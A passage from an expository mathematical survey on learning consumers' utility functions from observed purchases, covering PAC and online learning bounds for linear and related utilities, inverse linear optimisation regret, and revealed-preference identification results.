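Let $P$ be a probability distribution over pairs $(p, B)$. The learner does not know $P$, but it sees $m$ independent draws from it, each with the bundle the buyer chose. Write $x_U(p, B)$ for the choice of a buyer with utility function $U$. In the definition that Balcan and colleagues use, an algorithm learns a class $\mathcal{H}$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\delta > 0$ there is a sample size $m$ that works for every distribution $P$ and every $U$ in $\mathcal{H}$. "Works" means that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the algorithm outputs a function $\hat U$ such that

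$$\Pr_{(p,B) \sim P}\left[\,U(x_U(p,B)) \ne U(x_{\hat U}(p,B))\,\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

This is Valiant's standard, usually called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the learner has at least a 95% chance of finding a function that correctly predicts at least 95% of future purchases. A prediction is correct if the buyer would like the predicted bundle as much as the chosen one.

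The learner still has to assume a class of utility functions, since no finite sample is enough to learn concave ones in general. Balcan and colleagues also assume that ties have probability zero, which is true if $P$ has a density.

### Bounding every ratio of weights

Zadimoghaddam and Roth gave the first efficient algorithm for linear utilities. A buyer who takes more of good $i$ than of good $j$ must have $a_i/a_j \ge p_i/p_j$, so for each ordered pair of goods the algorithm stores $L_{ij}$, the largest price ratio $p_i/p_j$ at which the buyer did this. To predict a purchase, it picks any weights that satisfy $a_i/a_j \ge L_{ij}$ for every pair and computes what a buyer with those weights would take.

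The prediction can go wrong only if, for some pair, the buyer takes more of $i$ than of $j$ at a price ratio between $L_{ij}$ and the true $a_i/a_j$. Consider the range of price ratios just below the true value, and make it wide enough that such purchases have probability $\varepsilon/d^2$. If one purchase in the sample falls in this range, the pair will cause errors with probability at most $\varepsilon/d^2$ from then on. There are fewer than $d^2$ ordered pairs, so the total error is at most $\varepsilon$ if the sample hits the range for every pair. The probability that $m$ draws all miss a given range is at most

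$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{d^2}\right)^m \le e^{-m\varepsilon/d^2},$$

which is at most $\delta/d^2$ when $m \ge (d^2/\varepsilon)\ln(d^2/\delta)$. For 20 goods and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is about 72,000 purchases. (Zadimoghaddam and Roth use one parameter for both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.)

The method extends to separable concave functions whose slopes do not change too fast. The algorithm divides each good's range of amounts into $k$ steps and bounds the ratios between marginal utilities at the dividing points. This raises the number of unknowns from $d$ to $d(k+2)$, and the predicted bundles are only approximately right.

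The factor $d^2$ arises because the proof treats all the ratios as unrelated, although $d - 1$ of them determine the rest. Zadimoghaddam and Roth knew that the sample size must grow at least in proportion to $d$, and asked where the true growth rate lies between $d$ and $d^2$.

### Demand as a linear class

Balcan and colleagues treated the prediction of a purchase as a classification problem, in which the label of a pair $(p, B)$ is a whole bundle, and used this to show that the sample size grows roughly like $d/\varepsilon$.

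Each rule in a $D$-dimensional linear class scores every possible label and chooses the one with the highest score. The score is $w \cdot \Psi(\text{input}, \text{label})$, where $\Psi$ is a known function that outputs $D$ numbers and $w$ is a vector of $D$ unknown weights. A linear buyer similarly chooses the affordable bundle with the highest $a \cdot x$. However, the learning method needs a gap between the best label and all others, and there is no such gap if the labels are bundles, because infinitely many bundles are affordable and some are almost as good as the best.

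To create a gap, Balcan and colleagues consider only what they call admissible bundles, which cost exactly $B$ and contain at most one good in part. If the budget covers every good, the only admissible bundle is the full one. The buyer's choice is always admissible, because a buyer with linear utility buys all of one good before starting the next. Setting $\Psi$ equal to $x$ for admissible bundles and to zero for all others therefore makes linear demand a $d$-dimensional linear class.

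### The support vector machine

To find the weights, Balcan and colleagues use a support vector machine, a standard method in machine learning. It solves

$$\min_w \|w\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (x^t - y) \ge 1$$

for every observed purchase $x^t$ and every other admissible bundle $y$ at the same prices and budget. (If the full basket was affordable, the only condition is that its score is at least 1.) Any weights that explain the purchases without ties can satisfy these constraints after multiplication by a large enough number. The shortest such vector has the largest gap relative to its length.

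The learner needs few purchases because at most $d$ of them determine the solution $w$. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ of the constraints that hold with equality are enough to determine $w$, so the learner could discard all the other purchases, solve the problem again and get the same $w$.

The discarded purchases therefore act as a test. Take any $d$ purchases and the weights computed from them. If those weights are wrong with probability more than $\varepsilon$, they predict all the other $m - d$ purchases correctly with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^{m-d}$. There are $\binom{m}{d}$ ways to choose the $d$ purchases, so the probability that the method outputs bad weights is at most

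$$\binom{m}{d}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-d}.$$

This is below $\delta$ once $m$ is of order $(d\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. In the example with 20 goods, about 2,300 purchases are enough instead of 72,000.

Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had already proved the general bound for a different-looking algorithm, which finds the shortest vector in the convex hull of all the differences between chosen and rejected labels. Balcan and colleagues proved that this vector points in the same direction as the support vector machine's solution, which standard software can compute.

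A later paper, *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026), removes the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for anyone who repeatedly chooses the option with the highest linear score. Its method resembles the support vector machine but requires a larger gap in score between options that differ more: $w \cdot (x^t - y) \ge \|x^t - y\|$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $2(d + \ln(1/\delta))/m$, which reduces the number of purchases in the example to 920. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 parameters, the error fell in proportion to $1/m$, as the theory predicts.

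### Computing the second-best bundle

The support vector machine has a constraint for every admissible bundle the buyer rejected. With 20 goods priced at 1 each and a budget of 9.5, there are about 1.8 million admissible bundles for a single purchase. But for given weights $w$, the learner only has to check the highest-scoring admissible bundle other than $x^t$. If that bundle scores at least 1 less than $x^t$, so do all the others.

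Balcan and colleagues prove that the best and second-best bundles differ by a single transfer of money from one good to another. Suppose lentils, rice and beans have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each costs 1, and the budget is 1.5. The best bundle contains all the lentils and half the rice, for a utility of 0.65. The transfer that produces the second-best bundle must be into or out of rice, the good bought in part. Moving 0.5 from rice to beans gives a utility of 0.6, and moving 0.5 from lentils to rice gives 0.55, so the second-best bundle has utility 0.6. With $d$ goods there are only $d - 1$ such transfers to check.

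The published rule can fail when the budget runs out exactly as the buyer finishes a good. In that case, it considers only transfers to the next good in the buyer's order, so it can miss the second-best bundle when a later good is cheap. Suppose three goods cost 1, 1 and 0.1, the budget is 1, and the weights are in the proportion 100:90:8. The best bundle is one unit of good 1, worth 100. Replacing it with good 2 gives 90, but replacing a tenth of it with all of good 3 gives 98. The learner can correct the rule by checking every pair of a bought and an unbought good. If $P$ has a density, such budgets occur with probability zero.

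### Why the sample must grow with $d/\varepsilon$

To prove that no method can do much better, Balcan and colleagues construct $d - 1$ price vectors, one for each good $j$ from 2 to $d$. In the vector for good $j$, goods 1 and $j$ cost 1 and all others cost 10. The budget is always 1. Let good 1 have weight 1 and every other good either 2 or $1/2$, before rescaling. The buyer then takes one unit of good $j$ if its weight is 2 and one unit of good 1 if it is $1/2$. (The published proof uses weight 1 instead of $1/2$, which creates a tie.)

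The weights of goods 2 to $d$ are independent, so all $2^{d-1}$ combinations of answers are possible. The Natarajan dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs for which one can choose two different answers to each input and find, for every combination of these answers, a member of the class that produces it. Linear demand therefore has Natarajan dimension at least $d-1$.

A high Natarajan dimension forces a large sample because the answer to one price vector gives no information about the answer to another. Suppose one of the vectors occurs with probability $1 - 4\varepsilon$ and the other $d-2$ share the remaining $4\varepsilon$ equally. A learner that has not seen half of the rare vectors must guess their answers and gets half of them wrong on average. Its error is about $4\varepsilon \times \frac12 \times \frac12 = \varepsilon$. To see half of the rare vectors, it needs at least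 $(d-2)/2$ rare draws, which take about $(d-2)/(8\varepsilon)$ purchases on average. A learner that could set prices would avoid this wait by asking about each good in turn.

### The other families

The table compares the number of queries for exact learning with the number of random purchases, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Family | Exact learning, chosen prices | Statistical learning, random prices |
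|---|---|---|
| Linear | $O(nd)$ | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| SPLC, at most $\kappa$ segments per good | $O(n\kappa d)$ | $\kappa d/\varepsilon$, if the segment lengths are known |
| CES | 2 | $d/\varepsilon$, if $\rho$ is known |
| Leontief | 1 | 1 |

The conditions in the last column are there because the learner must be able to compute the function $\Psi$. For an SPLC function, $\Psi$ splits the amount of each good into segments, so it depends on the segment lengths. For a CES function with positive $\rho$, $\Psi$ raises each amount to the power $\rho$.

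The bound for CES functions has to hold for every distribution $P$, including those under which budgets are so large that the buyer usually takes the whole supply of most goods. The amounts bought then give only inequalities, as they do for a linear buyer. The bound therefore seems weak compared with the case where $\rho$ is known and no good runs out, in which a single purchase reveals all the weights.

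### Two nearly equal weights

The two kinds of guarantee differ most clearly for a buyer who is almost indifferent between two goods. Suppose the weights of rice and lentils are $1000/2001$ and $1001/2001$, so a kilogram of lentils is worth 1.001 kilograms of rice. Rice costs 1, the price of lentils is drawn uniformly from $[0.5, 2]$, and the budget is 0.5. The buyer buys lentils if they cost less than 1.001 and rice if they cost more.

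A learner that outputs equal weights mispredicts a purchase only when lentils cost between 1 and 1.001. This happens in about one purchase in 1,500, so equal weights are accurate enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Any ratio consistent with the sample is accurate enough if the sample includes a price just below 1.001 and one just above it, each within a range of probability 0.01. A sample of 368 random purchases includes both with probability at least 95%. The chance that any of those 368 prices lies between 1 and 1.001 is only about one in five, so the sample will probably contain no purchase that distinguishes this buyer from one with equal weights.

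An exact learner has to separate the two weights. They fit in 11 binary digits with a common denominator, so the binary search described earlier needs at most 46 queries. A learner that chose the prices but still accepted an error of 0.01 would need only seven halvings of the range from 0.5 to 2. In this example, choosing the prices reduces the number of purchases from 368 to 7, and requiring an exact result raises it to at most 46. Fatemi and colleagues suggest letting the learner choose the situations as future work on their more general problem.

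In some shops, the difference between the weights can never affect what the buyer purchases. If prices are in whole cents and both goods cost less than 10.00, the smallest possible price ratio above 1 is $999/998$, or about 1.00100, which is just above 1.001. A buyer who values lentils at 1.0005 kilograms of rice therefore makes the same purchases as the real buyer at every price this shop can charge.

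The same difference can make every prediction wrong if prices change. Suppose a shop starts to sell lentils at 1.0005 times the price of rice every day. The buyer always chooses lentils, but the learner that assigns equal weights to the two goods always predicts rice. The learner's guarantee doesn't rule this out because it applies only to the old distribution of prices.

| | Exact learning | Statistical learning |
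|---|---|---|
| Who picks the prices | The learner | An unknown random source |
| What may go wrong | Nothing, if the model is right | A share $\varepsilon$ of predictions, and with probability $\delta$ more than that |
| Queries or purchases, linear utility | $O(nd)$, whatever accuracy is needed | About $d/\varepsilon$, however many digits the weights have |
| Permitted weights | Fractions of bounded length | Any real numbers |
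| Prices at which the result is valid | All prices and budgets | New draws from the same source |

### A buyer outside the class

Both guarantees so far assume that the buyer has a utility function in the class. If the buyer makes even one mistake, an exact learner can output a function that is badly wrong. In the earlier search for a weight ratio of $5/3$, the first query set the price of lentils to 4, and the buyer took rice. Had the buyer taken lentils by mistake, the learner would have ruled out every ratio below 4 and eventually output 4. It would then mispredict the buyer's choices at all price ratios between $5/3$ and 4.

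Agnostic learning is statistical learning without the assumption that some function in the class predicts every purchase correctly. Let $\eta$ be the error of the best function in the class. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner's error must be at most $\eta + \varepsilon$. For example, if a buyer follows some linear utility function in 95% of purchases, the learner must predict at least $95\% - \varepsilon$ of them correctly.

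Balcan and colleagues obtain this guarantee from the same property as before, that a few purchases determine the learned function. The learner finds the largest set of purchases that a single linear function can explain, and treats the others as slips. The sample size is of order

$$\frac{d\log(d/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

(The published theorem has $1/\delta$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$.) The square greatly increases the number of purchases needed. About a hundred purchases are enough to notice that a rule is wrong 1% of the time rather than never, but it takes thousands to tell a rule that is wrong 31% of the time from one that is wrong 30% of the time. The theorem also does not bound the computation required, and Balcan and colleagues give no efficient way to find the largest explainable set.

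The agnostic guarantee is useful for a buyer who usually behaves linearly, but not for one whose choices always differ slightly from a linear buyer's. For example, a CES buyer with $\rho = 0.9$ and a small budget buys some of every good they value, while a linear function predicts a bundle with a fractional amount of at most one good. Every prediction is wrong, even if it is close to the real bundle, so the best linear function has error $\eta = 1$ and the guarantee is vacuous.

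### Prices set by someone else

Prices may be neither random nor under the learner's control. Amin and colleagues give the example of a franchise owner who must charge the prices the parent company sets but wants to predict sales to manage stock. Such prices may not follow a stable distribution, so the model lets an adversary choose them, even in response to the learner's earlier predictions. Each day the learner sees the prices, predicts the bundle and then observes the purchase. The aim is a mistake bound, a limit on the total number of wrong predictions over any number of days.

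If every weight is between 0 and 1 and is a multiple of a fixed step $h$, there are at most $(1 + 1/h)^d$ candidate buyers. The halving algorithm, which Amin and colleagues credit to Nick Littlestone, predicts the bundle that most of the remaining candidates would choose. After a mistake, it discards every candidate that would not have made the observed purchase, which removes at least half of those remaining. It therefore makes at most $d\log_2(1 + 1/h)$ mistakes, or 199 for 20 goods and weights with three decimals. But in that example it would have to go through $1001^{20}$ candidates, which is impossible in practice.

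To avoid the list, Amin and colleagues keep the entire region of weight vectors that fit the purchases so far, including those between the multiples of $h$. The algorithm draws a random vector from this region and predicts what a buyer with those weights would take. The probability of a mistake equals the share of the region that the purchase rules out, so frequent mistakes shrink the region's volume quickly. According to the proof, once the volume is below $h^d$, some weight has a range narrower than $h/2$. The algorithm can then round that weight to the nearest multiple of $h$, fix it, and continue with the others. They conclude that, with high probability, the number of mistakes is of order $d^2\log(1/h)$.

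However, a region with a tiny volume can still be long in the direction of every weight. Since purchases do not reveal the scale of the weights, the region always contains all scaled-down copies of the true weights. The range of a positive weight therefore never becomes narrower than $h$, so the algorithm never fixes any of these weights. With two goods, an adversary can keep setting the price ratio to halve the remaining region, and the algorithm will be wrong on about half the days forever. Drawing from the finite list of candidates instead of the region restores the bound, with at most $d\ln(1 + 1/h)$ expected mistakes, but may be hard to do efficiently.

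Amin and colleagues leave open whether the step $h$ is necessary. It is necessary for bounding the number of mistakes. When the weights can be any real numbers, an adversary can always choose a price ratio inside the range that is still possible. Whichever good the learner predicts, some buyer consistent with the earlier observations would take the other one, so no learner has a mistake bound.

### Counting lost utility instead of mistakes

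The mistakes such an adversary can force matter less and less. In the example with nearly equal weights, a buyer who followed the learner's recommendation of rice when lentils cost 1.0005 would lose only 0.05% of their utility. It may therefore make more sense to add up the lost utility than to count mistakes.

Researchers study this problem as online inverse linear optimisation. In each round, the learner sees a set of possible actions and recommends one. It then observes the action chosen by someone who maximises $w^* \cdot x$, where the vector $w^*$ is fixed but hidden. After $T$ rounds, the regret is

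$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w^* \cdot (x_t - \hat x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the chosen action and $\hat x_t$ the recommended one. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) interprets $w^*$ as the chooser's internal preference. For a linear buyer, $w^*$ contains the weights, and the actions are the bundles in the budget set. No distribution is necessary, and neither is a limit on the digits.

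The regret of early methods grew with the square root of $T$. By 2021 the best bound polynomial in $d$ was of order $d\log T$, but the computation became slower with every round. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) achieved the same bound in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* with a computation time per round that does not depend on $T$.

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed the dependence on $T$ with a fast algorithm whose total regret stays below a constant times $d$. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced this to order $\sqrt d$ with a randomised algorithm that has no polynomial bound on its running time. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gave a deterministic, polynomial-time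 algorithm with regret below $13\sqrt d$. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) derives the same order from a more general method.

These bounds assume that $w^*$ and all actions have length at most 1, and under that assumption no learner can guarantee a total loss of smaller order than $\sqrt d$. Suppose that the two options in round $i$ are the $i$-th standard basis vector and its negative, and that each entry of $w^*$ is $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random. Earlier rounds give no information about the current one, so the learner picks the wrong option half the time and loses $2/\sqrt d$ when it does. Over $d$ rounds, the expected loss is $\sqrt d$.

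The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues keeps an estimate $\hat w$ of the true vector $w^*$ and recommends the action $\hat x_t$ that is best under $\hat w$. When the chooser takes a different action $x_t$, let $z = x_t - \hat x_t$. Then $\hat w \cdot z \le 0$ but $w^* \cdot z \ge 0$, so the learner moves its estimate in the direction of $z$. It takes shorter steps in directions it has already explored. In the algorithm of Cai and colleagues this shortening is permanent, so each round can shorten the steps only slightly. Gupta and colleagues cancel the shortening once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the shortening was introduced, so each round can shorten the steps more.

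A bundle of goods in $[0,1]^d$ can have length greater than 1, but any two bundles are at most $\sqrt d$ apart. If we replace the distance bound in Gupta and colleagues' argument with $\sqrt d$, the argument bounds a buyer's total loss by $6.4d$, where one unit is the utility of everything on offer. For 20 goods, the buyer would lose at most 128 units from the recommendations, however many there were.

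Sakaue notes that finite regret does not limit the number of mistakes, because the learner can make infinitely many mistakes if the resulting losses shrink fast enough. But if the goods come in whole items, the number of mistakes can also be finite. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves this for actions that are bounded integer vectors, provided there is always a single best action. The true utility may have near-ties, because the proof requires only some vector of weights, not necessarily the true one, under which every chosen action beats its alternatives by a fixed margin.

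Several of these algorithms also tolerate imperfect choices. The bound of Cai and colleagues holds as long as each choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation. For choices that may be worse than that, Sakaue and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $d\ln T + \sqrt{\Delta\, d \ln T}$, where $\Delta$ is the total utility the buyer loses through errors. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) gives bounds that allow for corrupted observations when the sets of actions have a special combinatorial structure. Unlike the agnostic guarantee, the bound with $\Delta$ depends on the size of each error, so a buyer who is always slightly off weakens it only a little.

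## What choices identify when no formula for utility is assumed

The learners described so far are all given the structure of the buyer's utility function in advance, and often its exact formula. Economists usually assume much less. Preferences are monotone if the buyer always wants more of every good, continuous if a small enough change to two bundles never reverses a strict preference between them, and convex if a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Economists who make these assumptions usually also drop the cap of one unit per good. Under slightly stronger conditions, enough purchases will reveal how the buyer ranks any two bundles they do not like equally, but no fixed number of purchases reveals the whole ranking.

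### Buyers who switch back and forth

Beigman and Vohra's 2006 theorem rules out statistical learning for this large class. A simple case shows why. Suppose rice and lentils both cost 1 per kilogram, and the budget rises from 0.90 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. At each budget, the buyer takes 0.1 kilograms of one good and spends the rest on the other. There are 1,024 ways to choose which good gets the rest across the ten budgets, and a concave, increasing utility function can explain each of them. A purchase with a larger budget reveals a preference over every purchase with a smaller budget, and never the reverse. The revealed preferences therefore cannot form a loop, so such a utility function exists by Afriat's theorem.

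A learner that has seen nine of these purchases cannot tell whether the tenth will be mostly rice or mostly lentils. Seeing more purchases does not help if the number of budgets also grows. With 1,000 equally likely budgets between 0.9 and 1, a learner that has seen 500 purchases knows the purchase for at most half of the budgets and can only guess the rest.

Beigman and Vohra measure the richness of a class of functions by its fat-shattering dimension. For a margin $\gamma$, this is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a threshold so that the class contains a function for every pattern of highs and lows. An output is high if it is at least $\gamma$ above the threshold for its input, and low if it is at least $\gamma$ below. In the example, the inputs are the budgets and the output is the amount of rice, which is either 0.1 or at least 0.8. With a threshold of 0.45 and a margin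 of 0.35, all the patterns occur for any number of budgets, so the dimension is infinite. Zadimoghaddam and Roth explain that this is why no finite sample is enough.

Beigman and Vohra make learning possible by limiting how abruptly purchases can change with the budget. A demand function is income-Lipschitz with constant $L$ if changing the budget by $b$ changes the purchase by at most $Lb$. Suppose the learner knows that $L = 5$. Switching from mostly rice to mostly lentils moves the bundle by about 1, which requires a budget change of at least about 0.2, so the buyer cannot switch between budgets of 0.90 and 0.99.

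Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, state that for a known $L$, the number of random purchases needed is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, whatever the distribution of prices. The error is the average squared distance between the predicted and actual bundles, so a slightly wrong prediction counts as a small error instead of a complete failure. If prices are uniformly distributed, the learner need not know $L$. Gauthier and colleagues credit this result to a 2020 paper by Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, and note that the paper gives no explicit procedure for computing the required constants.

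### What the whole demand function reveals

Even the entire demand function, which gives the buyer's purchase at every price vector and budget, does not always determine the buyer's preferences. *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (Mas-Colell, 1977) gives an example, due to Lloyd Shapley, of two different preferences that lead to the same purchases. Both are monotone and strictly convex, but they rank some pair of bundles $x$ and $y$ in opposite orders.

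This can happen because a purchase shows only the slope of the buyer's indifference curve at the bundle bought. An indifference curve joins bundles the buyer likes equally. To compare two distant bundles, the learner has to trace the curves from these slopes. In Shapley's example, two different families of curves have the same slopes.

Mas-Colell rules out such cases with a Lipschitz condition on preferences. Let $R(z)$ be the set of bundles at least as good as $z$, and let $\operatorname{dist}$ be the distance from a bundle to this set. Within any bounded region that stays away from zero amounts, there must be a number $H$ such that

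$$\operatorname{dist}(x, R(z)) \le H \operatorname{dist}(y, R(z))$$

whenever the buyer is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, and $z$ is close to $x$. In other words, the gap between two neighbouring indifference curves at one place is at most $H$ times the gap at any other. Two buyers whose preferences are continuous, monotone, strictly convex and Lipschitz in this sense have the same demand function only if they have the same preferences.

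In 1978 Mas-Colell studied finite data. Suppose the learner's list of purchases grows so that the observed prices and budgets come arbitrarily close to every possible combination. After each purchase, the learner picks any preference that fits the list so far. If the buyer's demand function is income-Lipschitz and satisfies a condition on its behaviour near zero prices, the fitted preferences converge to the buyer's true preference. So if the buyer prefers $x$ to $y$, the fitted preferences also rank $x$ above $y$ from some point on.

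This is identification in the limit. The learner does not know when that point has come, because the current fitted preference may still be wrong about $x$ and $y$.

### From two purchases to a comparison

Malhotra and colleagues prove that the learner can tell when the data settle how the buyer ranks any given pair. If the buyer strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, then after finitely many purchases every preference that fits the data ranks $x$ above $y$. Their theorem requires the same conditions on preferences as Mas-Colell's 1977 result. The learner does not need to choose the prices, as long as the observed prices eventually come close to every possible price vector.

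A diagram with two goods shows how this works, with rice on the horizontal axis and lentils on the vertical axis. The buyer is Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, and so spends half the budget on each good and ranks bundles by the product $x_1x_2$, but the learner does not know this. The bundle $x = (4, 1)$ is at the lower right and $y = (1, 2)$ is at the upper left. Their products are 4 and 2, so the buyer prefers $x$.

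At prices $(1, 4)$ and a budget of 8, the buyer takes $x$. The budget line runs from 8 kilograms of rice on the horizontal axis to 2 kilograms of lentils on the vertical axis. The point $y$ would have cost 9, so it lies just above the line, and we can't infer directly from this purchase whether the buyer prefers $x$ to $y$.

The point $z = (2, 1.4)$ is just below the same line, since it would have cost 7.6, so the buyer prefers $x$ to $z$. At prices $(7, 10)$ and a budget of 28, the buyer takes $z$. This second budget line is steeper and passes just above $y$, which would have cost 27, so the buyer prefers $z$ to $y$. By transitivity, the buyer prefers $x$ to $y$. The learner can conclude this with certainty without knowing the formula for utility.

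The purchases do not have to be exactly $x$ and $z$. Because $z$ and $y$ cost strictly less than the respective budgets, nearby prices lead to the same conclusion, and a sequence of prices that comes arbitrarily close to every price vector eventually includes such prices.

### Why some pairs always remain undecided

After these two purchases, the learner still cannot compare $x$ with $(1, 2.2)$. The buyer prefers $x$, because 4 is more than 2.2, but $(1, 2.2)$ is above both budget lines. Another buyer could make the same two purchases and also choose $(1, 2.2)$ at prices $(1, 3)$ with a budget of 7.6, when $x$ would have cost 7. That buyer prefers $(1, 2.2)$ to $x$, and the three purchases contain no loop.

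More purchases would settle this comparison, but not all comparisons. For any bundle $x$, the purchases so far divide the diagram into bundles that must be better than $x$, bundles that must be worse, and bundles that could be either. The learner constructs the first two regions from finitely many budget lines and bundles, so their boundaries consist of straight segments. If the buyer's preferences are strictly convex, the indifference curve through $x$ has no straight segments and cannot coincide with these boundaries. Some bundles near the curve therefore remain undecided, even though the buyer is not indifferent between them and $x$.

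For the Cobb–Douglas buyer, one can calculate how many purchases the shortest chain from $(4, 1)$ to another bundle must contain. Suppose a link in the chain divides the amount of rice by $r$. The next bundle is affordable only if its utility $x_1x_2$ is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac1r\right)^2$$

times that of the bundle bought. Many short links lose less utility in total than a few long ones. If the two bundles are almost equally good, the chain can afford to lose very little, so it must be long.

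| Bundle compared with $(4, 1)$ | Its utility (that of $(4, 1)$ is 4) | Purchases in the shortest chain |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | 2 | 2 |
| $(1, 3)$ | 3 | 6 |
| $(1, 3.9)$ | 3.9 | 75 |
| $(1, 3.99)$ | 3.99 | 767 |

These numbers assume the best possible prices. They grow without limit as the second utility approaches 4, and at exactly 4 no chain exists. So a learner that has waited a long time for an answer cannot tell whether the buyer is indifferent or the chain is very long.

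The number of purchases sufficient for a pair with a strict preference is always finite, but it varies between pairs and has no upper limit. Exact learning would require a single number sufficient for all pairs. Choosing the prices does not help, because whatever the learner asks, more than one preference still fits the answers when it stops. Malhotra and colleagues stress that the number of observations in their theorem is finite but not fixed in advance.

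Approximate predictions of purchases are easier. Malhotra and colleagues prove that, for any closed and bounded set of price vectors with no zero prices and any $\varepsilon > 0$, after enough observations the bundles that the buyer might still choose at any of these prices all lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true choice. The learner can also compute the accuracy of its current predictions from the data. But the number of observations needed again depends on the buyer. A buyer who switches between rice and lentils a thousand times as the budget rises requires more observations than one who never switches, and without a known $L$ there is no limit on the number of switches.

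The learner in these results needs the Lipschitz condition on preferences because of examples like Shapley's, but no finite list of purchases can show whether a buyer satisfies it.

### Choices between two options

Instead of setting prices, an experimenter can ask a person to choose between two options. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) studies when preferences fitted to such choices converge to the person's true preference. Continuity and a wide enough range of questions do not guarantee convergence.

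Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the person always prefers the larger number. The experimenter asks about more and more pairs, which eventually come close to every possible pair, but never offers 0 itself. After each answer, the experimenter fits a utility function that equals 1 at option 0, falls linearly to 0 at option $1/k$, and then rises linearly back to 1 at option 1. If $1/k$ is smaller than every number offered so far, this function explains all the choices, but it ranks 0, the worst option, level with 1, the best. The experimenter has to increase $k$ as smaller numbers are offered, but the fitted function still makes the same mistake about 0.

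In a much worse failure, fitted preferences can explain every observed choice and yet converge to complete indifference between all options. An early version of *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) proves that such fitted preferences exist for any continuous preference over bundles in a bounded range. The fitted preferences can do this despite being continuous, because continuity does not limit how sharply they can change between the options already offered.

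For bundles of goods, monotonicity prevents this. Suppose a person prefers $x$ to $y$. Eventually the experimenter offers a choice between a bundle slightly smaller than $x$ and a bundle slightly larger than $y$, and the person takes the first. Any monotone preference that fits this choice must also rank $x$ above $y$. Chambers and colleagues prove that if the true and fitted preferences are all continuous and strictly monotone, the fitted preferences converge to the true one, regardless of which fitted preferences the experimenter picks. This holds even though a person who chooses $x$ over $y$ may be indifferent between them.

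Chambers and colleagues also allow the person to make mistakes, as long as they are always more likely to choose the better option. The experimenter then picks the preference that contradicts the fewest choices, and this estimate also converges to the true preference. To get one bound on the number of choices that holds for every preference in the class, they assume that the class has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of pairs for which every pattern of answers is possible.

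One such class contains people who rank lotteries over $d$ prizes by expected utility, so each person is described by $d$ numbers. If the probability of choosing the better lottery always exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount, estimating the utilities to within $\eta$ takes at most on the order of $\eta^{-8(d-1)}\ln(1/\delta)$ choices. With three prizes, halving $\eta$ multiplies this bound by 65,536.

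### What the formula adds

Balcan and colleagues can learn a CES buyer's utility function from two queries because they assume its formula. In the earlier example, a buyer with a budget of 0.5 took $(0.1, 0.4)$ of fruit and vegetables at prices $(1, 1)$ and $(1/6, 1/6)$ at prices $(1, 2)$. From these choices, the learner found $\rho = 1/2$ and the weights $(1/3, 2/3)$. The learner can then predict that at prices $(2, 1)$ and the same budget, the buyer will take 0.028 kilograms of fruit and 0.444 of vegetables.

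Without the formula, the two purchases show only that the buyer prefers the first bundle to the second, and each bundle to the others that were affordable when it was bought. At prices $(2, 1)$, the buyer might take any amount of fruit from zero to a sixth of a kilogram and spend the rest of the budget on vegetables. The CES formula narrows this range to a single bundle, and also gives a single bundle for every other price vector and budget. The data do not test the formula, because with two goods the learner needs both purchases to compute the two unknowns.

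The exact guarantee for a linear buyer depends on both linear utility and a limit on the number of digits. Because utility is linear, the buyer is willing to trade rice for lentils at the same rate whatever they already have, so a rate measured with a small budget also applies to large purchases. Without linearity, the learner would have to measure the rate separately at every bundle. The limit on digits lets the learner find the rate exactly.

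A learner can sometimes discover that its formula is wrong. If amounts are uncapped, buyers with linear, CES or Leontief utility double their purchases when their budget doubles, a property called homotheticity. Gauthier and colleagues test for such properties by fitting a demand function to random purchases and measuring how far it is from having the property. If the distance is greater than the error in the fitted function could explain, they conclude that the buyer does not have the property. The test wrongly rejects a buyer who has the property with probability at most $\delta$. A buyer who passes may still violate it slightly, and even a perfectly homothetic buyer need not have a linear, CES or Leontief utility function.

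## Indivisible goods and buyers without a fixed budget

The buyers considered so far could usually take any fraction of a good and had no use for unspent money. In most auctions and many shops, goods come in whole items and buyers keep whatever they do not spend. The learner then posts a price for each of $d$ items and sets no budget. The buyer has a value $v(S)$, in money, for every set $S$ of items, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and takes the set that maximises

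$$v(S) - \sum_{j \in S} p_j.$$

This difference is the buyer's surplus, and economists call such a buyer quasi-linear. The learner asks the demand query mentioned earlier, which also reveals the scale of the values.

With a single item, binary search finds a whole-number value between 0 and 1,023 in ten queries. Ten queries are also enough for any number of items if a set's value is the sum of its items' values, because the learner can then run all the searches at once.

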